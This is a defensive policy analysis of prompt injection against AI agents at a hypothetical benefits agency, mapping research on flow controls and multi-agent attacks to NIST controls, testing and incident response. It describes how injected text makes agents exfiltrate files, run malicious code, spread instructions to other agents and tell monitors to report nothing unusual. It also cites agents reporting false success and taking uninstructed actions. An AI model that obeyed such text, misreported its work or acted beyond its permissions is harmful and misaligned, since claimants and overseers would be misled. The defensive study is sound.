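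FIDES relies on correct labels, which is a large assumption. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is a fair way to test the mechanism, but an agency has no list of the fields that attackers will choose. If the agency trusted the "employer name" field on a form because the field is short, an attacker could put an instruction there and FIDES would show it to the planning model.

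The formal guarantee also covers only direct flows, so people could still learn confidential information from which tools the agent calls. If an agent booked hospital taxis only for claimants with a certain illness, the taxi company could infer the illness from a booking that never mentioned it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect bar an agent that had read anything confidential from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

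The main drawback of these controls is that agents complete fewer tasks. The table shows how often each agent finished its task when nobody was attacking it. The averages are simple means of the four settings.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
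| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Some of the losses occurred because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that prompt injection exploits. Other losses occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or called tools it didn't need. Using o1, a stronger model from the same period, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some of the losses should shrink as models improve.

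An organization can partly predict how much flow rules will disrupt an agent from the kind of work the agent does. Costa and colleagues classified a task as data dependent if the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return. This was true of 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks. An assistant answering a question about a late payment can mostly follow a fixed sequence of fetching the files, drafting an explanation and sending it. An agent investigating suspected fraud has to decide where to look next based on what it has just read, so flow rules would interrupt it far more often.

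These designs also take work to set up. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it sees any results, so developers must document the format of every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed this documentation to reach reasonable performance on two benchmarks, and describes writing it as a modest, one-time job. For an agency with old case systems and poor documentation, it might be a substantial project.

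### Successors in 2026

Later work has tried to recover the tasks lost to flow controls and close the gaps in their guarantees. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who include most of the people behind FIDES, argue that flow-controlled agents are usually compared unfairly with unprotected ones. A flow-controlled agent fails a task when the policy blocks an action, while the unprotected agent may do anything. They point out that in practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before taking consequential actions. A flow-controlled agent needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with policy.

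On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia, a new agent that knows the policies and takes them into account when planning, completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES overall (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

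A caseworker who sees fewer approval requests can give each one more attention instead of approving it unread. But Prudentia replaces some approvals with broader ones. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the whole email as trusted instead of approving ten actions. That endorsement would also cover any instruction hidden in the email.

Prudentia also blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, where 14.6% to 61.1% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent. It needed no approvals and generally completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, because injected text no longer distracted it. The user tasks were very simple, though. The agent had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

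Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They used a proof-checking program to verify that the rules hold for any agent written in the language. Their test agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. These results are partly due to letting plans explicitly endorse untrusted data before the agent has read any of it. An overly permissive plan can endorse too much, and both successful attacks relied on endorsed data.

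*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer screen. Their plans contain alternative branches for whatever the screen may show. The new risk is "branch steering", in which an attacker manipulates what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a legitimate but wrong branch of its plan.

Other designs relax the labels themselves. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes systems that let an agent process untrusted data and block only specific dangerous destinations. The survey covers RTBAS, which, according to Kolluri and colleagues, relies partly on a language model's judgement to estimate which inputs affected an output. Such estimates can prevent needless refusals, but the protection again depends partly on a model's judgement.

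An overlay probably shouldn't require any one of these designs, because they are new and still changing. AC-4(1) already describes the general mechanism, and NIST could explain in the discussion text how it applies to tool calls.

### Replies only to the address on file

The benefits agency could adopt a simple flow rule without any of these research systems. It would replace the assistant's general email tool with one that takes a case number and the reply text, but no address. Software outside the model would check that the case number matches the claimant whose files the assistant's credential covers, then look up that claimant's address and send the reply there.

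Suppose the landlord's letter again contains an instruction to send all 12 files to an outside address. The model may try to follow it, but has no way to specify that address. If it includes the files in its reply, they go to the claimant, who is normally allowed to read them. If a file contains something the claimant isn't allowed to see, such as the investigator's note, the agency would still need to use reader labels or keep that document out of the assistant's reach.

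The rule works only if the agency closes the other ways out:

- **The address record.** If an email saying "I have moved" can make the assistant change the address on file, the attacker can change it first and ask for the files afterwards. Address changes need a separate process that the assistant can't complete alone.
- **Links and images.** An injection could make the assistant put a link in the reply with details from the file written into the web address. If the claimant clicks it, or their email program loads an image from it, those details go to the attacker's server. An output filter under SI-15 could remove every link that doesn't lead to the agency's website.
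- **Other tools.** Denial by default should also cover web searches, calendar invitations and any tool that the agency adds later.

Closing these gaps cuts the number of files that an injection can send to a stranger by these routes from 12 to zero. An attacker who plants instructions in 500 cases gains nothing from the repeated attempts, because the message goes to the right claimant whether or not the injection succeeds.

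But the false message about an appeal deadline would still get through, and a landlord in a dispute over housing payments might want it sent. The message goes to the correct recipient, discloses nothing improper and contains no suspicious link for the output filter to catch. The agency's system sends it from an official address, which makes the claimant more likely to believe it.

### Why secrecy is easier to protect than accuracy

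Software can enforce secrecy without interpreting the text. It needs data on where a piece of information came from, who may read it and where it's about to go. To detect a false deadline in a reply, software would need the true deadline and a way to interpret what the sentence claims.

An integrity label doesn't solve this, because it records who may have influenced a statement, not whether the statement is true. A caseworker's note is trusted, for example, but may contain a mistake. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which FIDES would then send to the right person. They note that a stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but at the benefits agency, that policy would block every reply that drew on a claimant's letter, even if the letter was accurate.

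The agency can therefore forbid sending a case file to a stranger and lose almost nothing, because no legitimate reply requires it. But forbidding untrusted influence would end the service, since nearly every legitimate reply uses information from outside the agency.

The two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent show the same limit. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent made the attacker's payment by doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues observe that similar cases remained in four independently built systems, including one in which an agent faithfully quoted text from a hotel review. They suggest these cases mark the "semantic limit" of flow defences.

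The agency can still protect the facts that matter most. The assistant could leave the appeal deadline blank, and software would fill it in from the case record. SI-15 could support checking any other date or amount in the reply against the record, if an overlay defined "expected content" that way. A caseworker could approve any message telling a claimant that they have lost a right or owe money. None of these measures would catch a reply that gives the correct deadline but wrongly advises the claimant not to appeal.

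The agency should also reconsider its impact rating. It rated the integrity impact as low because the assistant can't alter the case files. But the assistant produces official information, and a claimant who believes a false reply could lose months of benefits.

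## What changes when several agents work together?

Dividing a task among several agents gives injected instructions more places to enter and spread. It also lets an organization separate the agent that reads text from untrusted sources from the one that holds private records. Whether the division makes the system safer depends mostly on what the agents are allowed to send each other.

NIST describes multi-agent systems as "multiple agents working in concert" and plans to address them in the same volume as single agents. That makes sense because each agent in a group still needs its own limits on access and outgoing information. But those limits don't cover what one agent may accept from another.

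### Messages, memory and delegated authority

In a typical group, an agent called the orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. If a sub-agent reads a web page containing an injection and copies part of the injection into its report, the attacker's words reach the orchestrator as a message from inside the system, which a filter on incoming email doesn't check.

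Agents may also share memory, such as a file of notes that later sessions load. An injection saved there can affect an agent that never read the original page.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines agents that create sub-agents while running. A new sub-agent may inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none. If it inherits everything, it also inherits any injection the parent has read. The team successfully attacked the standard version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. The same weaknesses appeared with models from five other vendors, so the team blames the framework's design rather than a particular model.

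Delegation also passes authority from one agent to the next. Cai and colleagues propose that a sub-agent *b* should reach only the resources its role allows:

Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*))

Here ρ(*b*) is the sub-agent's role and τ gives the resources permitted for that role. By itself, this rule doesn't compare the sub-agent's access with its parent's. An agent that can't open case files could ask one that can to open them, making the second agent a confused deputy. To prevent this, permission should come from the person the system is serving, and each delegation should be able to narrow that permission but not broaden it. At the benefits agency, agents would pass along the credential for one claimant's 12 files with the task, and none could exchange it for a broader one.

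### Attacks through the orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three open-source frameworks running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. In the simplest attack, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The file contains a fake error message claiming that the user must run the file as a program to read it. The file-reading agent reports the error, the orchestrator looks for a way around it, and another agent runs the attacker's code.

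In the main test, a web page led the system to download and open a malicious file. The attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on how the framework coordinated its agents. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to, but systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of web attack trials.

One agent's refusal did not protect the group. In several runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the coding agent run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version and a third agent ran it.

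Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets the reports that agents use to coordinate. It still fits the usual broad definition of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker's text arrives in content that the system reads. Older injections succeeded at most 1% of the time in their tests, but the tests used only three fixed templates, so this result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

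In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a group of six agents that analyzed financial documents. They tried 50 versions of each attack on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among the three. The table shows the results with only written instructions to protect the agents, with each of four defences added separately, and with all four together.

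| Where the attack enters | Instructions only | Signed messages | Boundary checks | Tools limited by role | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

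Attacks through material from outside tools still succeeded most often. Some of the attacks between agents start from an agent that is already compromised, so the 31% rate is not the chance that an outsider could carry out the whole attack. Limiting each agent's tools didn't change that rate, probably because a misled agent can still misuse the tools its role needs.

Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the agents' written instructions but not against the four defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. They also report a combined success rate of 4.2%, but the figures in the last column average about 3.2% across the 14 attacks. The classifier used in the boundary checks wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. If its errors were independent, about 29% of tasks with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm.

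### Instructions that spread

A prompt injection can include instructions for an agent to pass it on to other agents. Lee and Tiwari called this "prompt infection" in 2024. According to Triedman and colleagues, such instructions led groups of agents running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) reports tests on agents that keep memory files between sessions. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the planted idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it. If an infected agent has *k* contacts and infects each with probability *p*, it infects *pk* others on average, so the infection tends to grow when *k* is greater than 1/*p*. In one example, the infection rate at the third step was about 16%, which would put the threshold at just over six contacts.

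Stored files also make an infection hard to remove. In the *AgentWorm* (2026) tests, malicious text written to an agent's configuration file was still there after five restarts in every case. The agent didn't always act on it, though. The model Kimi-K2.5 often saved the malicious configuration but blocked many of the resulting commands when it restarted.

Other groups of agents have resisted attacks better. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), prompts meant to extract a secret from a group chat mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In a system where a root agent directs sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. These tests are too small to give reliable success rates.

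### Controls between agents

NIST's catalogue has controls for separating the parts of a system and for identifying them to each other. Its predictive AI outline lists some of these controls, but NIST hasn't adapted any of them for groups of agents, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | In the predictive outline | What a multi-agent version would have to specify |
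|---|---|---|---|
| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | No | Not listed | Which agents must prove their identity before exchanging messages |
| SC-32, System Partitioning | No | Candidate | Which agents to separate, and what may pass between them |
| SC-39, Process Isolation | Yes | Candidate | A separate process and memory for each agent |
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | Yes | Candidate | Checks on every request that one agent makes to another |
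| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Worked entry | Access that can only narrow when an agent delegates a task |
| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Yes | Not listed | Permitted message fields, and labels that follow data between agents |
| CA-3, Information Exchange | Yes | Candidate | Terms for exchanges with other organizations' agents |

Under IA-9, an organization names services that its system must identify and authenticate before they communicate. If an overlay named every agent, an outsider's program couldn't pose as one of them. But authenticating the sender doesn't show that a message is safe, because a hijacked agent still signs its messages with a genuine key.

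This makes it hard to know how far Paul and Nandy's result for signed messages, a drop from 31% to 2.8%, would apply elsewhere. They attribute the drop to attackers being unable to forge signatures, but an attacker who controls an agent's output doesn't need to forge one. Their messages also carried a record of every earlier contributor, which could help if the receiving software restricted messages derived from outside text. In the discussion text for IA-9, NIST mentions "provenance graphs", a similar record, as a way to identify services.

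SC-32 requires an organization to place components of its choosing in separate physical or logical domains. CSF Tools' *SC-32* shows that the control is not in the low, moderate or high baseline. An overlay could set the control's parameters so that an agent that reads outside text is always in a separate domain from one that holds records. But NIST mentions restricting the flow of information between domains only in the control's discussion text, so an organization could satisfy the control with two separated agents that send each other unrestricted text.

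SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each running process, which keeps one process from changing another's code. STIGViewer's *Process Isolation* lists the control in all three baselines. An injection can work without changing code, because it arrives through a permitted channel and affects what the model does next. Several agents can also run inside one process, and SC-39 alone would not separate them.

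These three controls make it harder to impersonate an agent or tamper with it. AC-3 and AC-4, applied to messages between agents as well as to tools, are the main controls that limit what a hijacked agent can do to the others.

### The agency assistant as three agents

Suppose the benefits agency divides its assistant into three agents. The mail agent reads the claimant's question but can't open files or send replies. The records agent uses the temporary credential to read that claimant's 12 files. The reply agent sends the answer to the address on file.

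Each agent would satisfy Meta's rule against combining all three risky properties. The mail agent processes untrusted text, the records agent processes untrusted text and reads private data, and the reply agent handles private data and communicates externally. The group still has all three properties, so its safety depends on the links between the agents.

In the safer version, only fixed fields pass between the agents:

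1. The mail agent chooses one of 20 question types, such as "payment late".
2. The records agent receives that choice, reads the files and chooses one of 30 findings, such as "form missing".
3. The reply agent receives the finding and sends the matching paragraph, which staff have approved in advance. Ordinary software fills in names, dates and amounts from the case record.

Software between the agents rejects anything other than the 20 allowed values, and the claimant's identity comes from the website's sign-in. An injection in the question can make the mail agent choose the wrong type, but it can't pass an instruction to the records agent. The choice carries at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits of information, and none of the values is a command to disclose a file.

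A landlord's letter in the case file could still hijack the records agent. That agent could then return the wrong finding, and the claimant might receive a request for a form the agency already has. But the records agent couldn't send the files to anyone or invent an appeal deadline.

This protection would make the system less flexible, because questions that fit none of the 20 types would have to go to a caseworker and the replies would be less specific. The reply agent's remaining work would also not need a language model, so the agency could replace the agent with ordinary software.

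Now suppose the agency finds the replies too rigid and lets the agents write summaries to each other. A claimant pastes in a message from their landlord. The message contains a hidden instruction to report that a supervisor has confirmed the appeal deadline has passed. The mail agent includes this claim in its summary. The records agent receives the claim in a properly signed message from another agency agent and repeats it, and the reply agent tells the claimant that the deadline has passed.

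Every agent has used only its own permissions and stayed in its own partition, but the result is the same false reply that a single assistant could have sent. The credential and the fixed address still keep the files from strangers, as they did before the split.

A single "notes" field would reopen this route. Checking the message's format wouldn't help, because any sentence is valid in a text field. Paul and Nandy's boundary checks covered format and length and included a classifier to detect instructions, but on their own they left the success rate of attacks between agents at 31%.

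### Separation against exposure

The argument for dividing work among agents is that an attacker has to get through several of them, each with limited access. If each of three agents had an independent 16% chance of following the injected text it received, an injection would take over all three about 0.4% of the time. An attacker who made 500 attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

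The agents are unlikely to fail independently, especially if they run on the same model. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, a prompt that worked well on one agent was also likely to work on others. The real chance of an attack getting through all three could therefore be much higher than 0.4%.

The argument against dividing work among several agents is that each link between them gives an injection another way to spread. Counting each direction separately, five agents have four links in a one-way chain, eight in a star where four agents exchange messages with a central one, and 20 in a group where everyone can message everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) used these three layouts to fit a model of how text spreads, tracking a random codeword through five rounds of messages. The model could also reproduce the rough course of spread in real attacks. The codeword's spread is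 weak evidence of how far a harmful instruction would travel, because agents have no reason to refuse to pass on a random codeword.

Counting links also treats them all as equally dangerous. In the agency's system, a link that can carry only one of 20 question types adds very little exposure, but a link that carries free text can undo the separation.

Neither Triedman and colleagues nor Paul and Nandy compared a group of agents with a single agent that had the same task and permissions, so their success rates don't measure the effect of dividing the work. Their results do show that giving agents separate roles isn't enough to stop prompt injection. In AutoGen, one of the frameworks that Triedman and colleagues attacked, different agents read files, wrote code and ran it, and the attack succeeded by using their cooperation. The evidence favors separation only where software outside the models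 restricts what the agents can pass on.

The agency can impose such restrictions because it runs all three agents. It has less control if it accepts messages from a bank's or a claimant's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an organization can't see or control how a compromise spreads through another organization's agents before reaching its own. A compromised agent may also reword the injection before passing it on, so a filter for known phrases could miss it.

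CA-3 would require the agency to approve and document exchanges with outside systems, and an agreement could limit those exchanges to fixed fields. Without that limit, the agency would have to treat a message from the bank's agent like an email from a stranger, even if the bank had signed it.

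## Who accepts the risk that remains, and how is it watched?

In a US federal agency, the authorizing official accepts the risk that remains after controls are in place. For an agent exposed to prompt injection, that decision can go out of date quickly, because a new model, tool or attack changes the risk even if everyone follows the rules. The agency therefore has to keep testing and monitoring the agent after the official accepts the risk.

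Suppose the benefits agency's assistant can now open only one claimant's 12 files and reply only to the address on file. A hidden instruction in a landlord's letter can still make it falsely tell the claimant that the appeal deadline has passed. The official has to decide whether the agency may run the assistant despite this risk.

### From a known weakness to a signed decision

Six controls in NIST's catalogue cover this work. NIST has not published a version of them for agents, so the last column of the table is inference.

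| Control | What it requires | In the moderate baseline? | What prompt injection demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-3, Risk Assessment | Identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate likelihood and harm, and update the results after significant changes | Yes | A list of every place where outsiders' text can reach the model, and every tool the model can then call |
| RA-7, Risk Response | Respond to findings in line with the organization's tolerance for risk | Yes | A stated reason for accepting what no control removes |
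| CA-5, Plan of Action and Milestones | Record how the organization will correct known weaknesses | Yes | Deadlines for individual measures, since the weakness itself has no completion date |
| CA-6, Authorization | Have a senior official authorize the system before it operates | Yes | An approval tied to particular tools, data and model versions |
| CA-8, Penetration Testing | Attack the systems the organization names, as often as it specifies | No | Testers who adapt their attacks to the defences |
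| CA-7, Continuous Monitoring | Track chosen measures and keep assessing the controls | Yes | New injection tests after each model update, and a watch on the agent's tool calls |

Likelihood is the hardest part of the risk assessment. An agency can use its own records to estimate how often staff lose laptops, but it can't predict how many people will send hidden instructions to a public mailbox or how skilled they will be. It can judge the possible harm more reliably, because it chose the assistant's tools. That includes harm to the claimant, even from a mistake that costs the agency very little.

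NIST's discussion of RA-7 lists several responses to a risk, including reducing, accepting, transferring and avoiding it. The agency could reduce this risk by having software insert appeal deadlines from the case record, or avoid it by sending all questions about appeals to a caseworker. A contract that made the model's vendor pay for errors would transfer some of the cost but wouldn't restore a missed appeal.

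In May, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five partner agencies announced joint guidance on agentic AI that favors avoiding risk at first. According to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, organizations should begin with low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. By that standard, an assistant that reads benefit files is a poor first project.

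A plan of action suits a weakness that someone can finish fixing, such as a missing software patch. If the agency entered "prompt injection" as a single item, it would stay open forever, or someone would close it after installing a filter even though the risk remained. The agency would do better to enter measures it can complete, such as moving deadlines out of the model's control by March 31. It could record the remaining risk as accepted, with a date for reviewing that decision.

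The official can also attach conditions to the approval. For this assistant, the conditions might limit the approval to one model version and four named tools, end it after six months, and require the agency to switch the assistant off if it sends a claimant a false deadline.

### Evidence the official could ask for

An official deciding whether to accept the remaining risk needs to know both the attack success rate and how many test attempts it is based on. Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to inject a false deadline and six succeed. The measured rate is 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.11% to 0.65%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 96% chance at the higher one.

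If no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. Two thousand small variations on one email are closer to one test than to 2,000, and a confidence interval doesn't account for attacks the testers didn't think of. The official should ask who designed the attacks and what they knew about the defences.

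The official also needs to know the worst action an injected agent could take. Testers can find most of the answer without fooling the model, by replacing it with a simple program that requests everything the agency wants to forbid, such as opening another claimant's file or writing to an outside address, and recording which requests succeed. Because the access rules are deterministic and sit outside the model, the results still hold after a model update, but not after a change to the tools or the access policy.

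This test doesn't cover the content of permitted messages, so someone still has to judge what harm a false reply could do. The official could then decide whether to accept a specific risk, that one claimant receives a false official message, rather than the risk of "prompt injection" in general.

The third piece of evidence is how quickly the agency can cut off the agent's access. An attacker's haul is limited by

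files exposed ≤ files per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to revoke)

At 50 files a second, the agency's original assistant could have copied all 40,000 files in 13 minutes and 20 seconds, so a plan to revoke its access within half an hour would have protected none of them.

A drill can measure how long it takes to revoke the agent's access. It should include every service the agent uses, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

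For false replies, how quickly the agency notices a problem matters far more than how quickly it revokes access. If the assistant sends 300 replies a day and the agency discovers a problem after five working days, staff may have 1,500 replies to check, and revoking access ten minutes sooner would hardly reduce that number.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

Only the high baseline includes penetration testing (CA-8), so an agency could authorize a moderate-impact assistant that nobody had tried to attack. An overlay could add CA-8 and specify what to test and how often. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, already recommends including AI technology in penetration testing plans.

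Adding CA-8 wouldn't guarantee a useful test. A tester could satisfy it by running a published list of old injections and reporting that nearly all failed, but adaptive attackers have broken defences that did well against such lists. An agent overlay would need to say that testers should know how the defences work, see why each attack failed and have time to revise it. The enhancement CA-8(2) comes closer because it calls for exercises that simulate a real adversary, but none of the baselines include it.

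The agency should run these tests on a copy of the system with invented claimants and no connection to real mailboxes. Federal incident practices from October 2026 recommend red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) with both people and AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices limit AI attackers to settings where they couldn't harm critical systems if they strayed out of scope.

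The agency should test again after a model update, because the new model may resist injection better or worse than the old one. Small tests can miss the difference. If the old model failed in six of 2,000 attempts and the new one in 12, the measured failure rate has doubled, but two equally resistant models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The agency could run a larger test, or set a maximum failure rate in advance and require the upper end of the new model's confidence interval to stay below it. It should also repeat attacks that worked before and write new ones for the new model.

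If a vendor hosts the model, the agency may not control when updates happen. Its contract could require notice of changes and continued access to the old version during testing. Without those terms, the system in use may differ from the one the official approved.

### Watching a running agent

Under CA-7, the organization chooses what to measure and how often, but it has little established practice to follow. In March, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems, based on three workshops and a literature review by CAISI. The report lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance.

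ExecutiveGov reported from the May workshop that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection. A hijacked assistant would still be using valid permissions. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", which would record activity inside the AI system that ordinary tools miss. For this assistant, the records could include the text the model read before each tool call. They would contain claimants' medical and financial details, so the agency would have to protect them as carefully as the case files.

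The agency can detect some signs of injection without looking inside the model. If a question about a late payment leads the assistant to request 30 other claimants' files, and those requests are refused, the refusals are good evidence of an attack even though no file has leaked. The agency could also plant a "canary", a fake case file that no legitimate task needs. If any program opened it, the agency would know that the access rules had failed. To catch false replies, staff or software would have to compare a sample of the assistant's replies with the case records.

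Attackers can also target the monitor. National Law Review notes that the October practices advise treating an agent's outputs as possible attacks on whatever monitors them. If the agency used a second language model to review the assistant's replies, the replies could carry an injected instruction to report nothing unusual. Counting refused requests with ordinary software avoids this problem.

### The incident practices of October 2026

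On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments where developers test models. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply" to those that deploy such agents.

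NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Actions caused by prompt injection therefore fall outside the category, an interpretation also published in National Law Review.

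Suppose the benefits assistant finds an old password in a case note and, without being told to, uses it to open restricted files. If the action is significant, it is a control incident. It would not be one if a landlord's letter had told the assistant to use the password. This distinction helps a developer decide whether to fix the model's own behavior or the way outside text reaches it.

Ordinary cybersecurity rules apply to the second case. Under federal law, an event is an incident if it unlawfully jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or if it violates security policy. Agencies must report incidents to CISA and must notify Congress of major ones within seven days. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, also applies. The NIST slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) place cases where AI is a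 "victim or target" within the existing definition.

NIST plans to update that guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A successful injection would fit best in Part A.

A false reply to a claimant is harder to classify, because no file leaks and nobody breaks into an account. The agency could treat it as a loss of integrity and should state this in its incident plan. Otherwise staff might log the reply as a model error and never look for the letter that caused it.

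Responders may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Models can give different outputs under similar conditions, so rerunning the case might not reproduce the action. An agency would be safer treating the event as a cybersecurity incident from the start, since the legal duties to report apply to that category. An event can also belong to both categories. For example, an attacker might inject a request for only one file, and the agent might break into another system to get it.

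Much of the advice is useful to an agency even when an injection falls outside the definition. National Law Review lists shutting down the affected agent, revoking the credentials that agent accessed, pausing similar agents and keeping tamper-evident logs. Before a restart, the operator should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and document the risk it still accepts. One replay would not be enough for an injection, because an attack that works one time in five will usually fail on a single try even without the stronger controls.

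### Criticism from outside the laboratories

Mitiga's co-founder and chief operating officer argued in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the organizations that agents harm. Mitiga sells services for detecting and responding to attacks on cloud systems, so it would gain if customers did more of the monitoring he recommends.

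He counts about 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, which four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the agents' actions reached an outside party, and none of the victims he names was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected. He objects that the definition excludes prompt injection. He also notes that the practices call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

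The first objection is about a gap in the guidance rather than the law, since an agency would still have to report a successful injection as a cybersecurity incident. He himself advises victims to report on that basis. The omission of identity matters more to an agency. The practices recommend revoking credentials and, according to ExecutiveGov, refer to a separate federal report on protecting identity tokens, but neither would show an agency that its assistant was misusing a valid token.

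His examples of delay are also relevant to how long organizations keep logs. He writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another. An organization that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days to save the evidence in the first case and would have lost it in the second.

### Military systems and the Defense Department's guide

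National security systems, which include many military and intelligence systems, have their own baselines, set out in Instruction 1253 from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2022). These baselines draw on the same NIST catalogue but don't use the high water mark, so a system keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system like the benefits assistant, with a low integrity rating, would start with the integrity controls for that level, so an official who underrated the harm of false messages would directly weaken its protection. The committee also publishes its own overlays, so a NIST overlay for agents would not automatically become part of its instruction.

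The Defense Department uses these baselines for all its systems, including those that are not national security systems. It also has a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI, updated in July 2025 (DoD, 2025). The guide offers advice and best practices, and system owners choose which of the listed controls to apply.

The guide never uses the term "prompt injection". It lists "injection attacks" among the threats to development infrastructure and again among 23 threats to deployed systems, but doesn't define them. It describes countermeasures only once for all 23 threats, and these include configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. For details, DoD refers readers to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

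Its control list for deployed systems is still more useful for agents than NIST's outline for predictive AI. It includes least privilege, input validation and output filtering, as well as AC-4 and SC-7(5), which the outline omits. But it doesn't explain how to apply them to a model that follows instructions in an email. Penetration testing appears only in the list for development, so a team working from the deployment list could overlook it after a model update.

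DoD's advice on residual risk is hard to reconcile when a weakness has no fix. The department requires a plan of action to track and close any unmitigated risk created by tailoring. But it also lets an official deploy a system with serious scan findings that the team can't fix, if the plan includes a justification and notes the remaining risk. The second approach suits prompt injection better, but it applies to scan findings, and an ordinary scan is unlikely to flag prompt injection.

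Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization. The team must still assess the model, and DoD says the system should need a new authorization if its risk changes. But a team can't tell whether a new model has changed the risk of prompt injection without testing for it, and the guide doesn't prescribe such a test.

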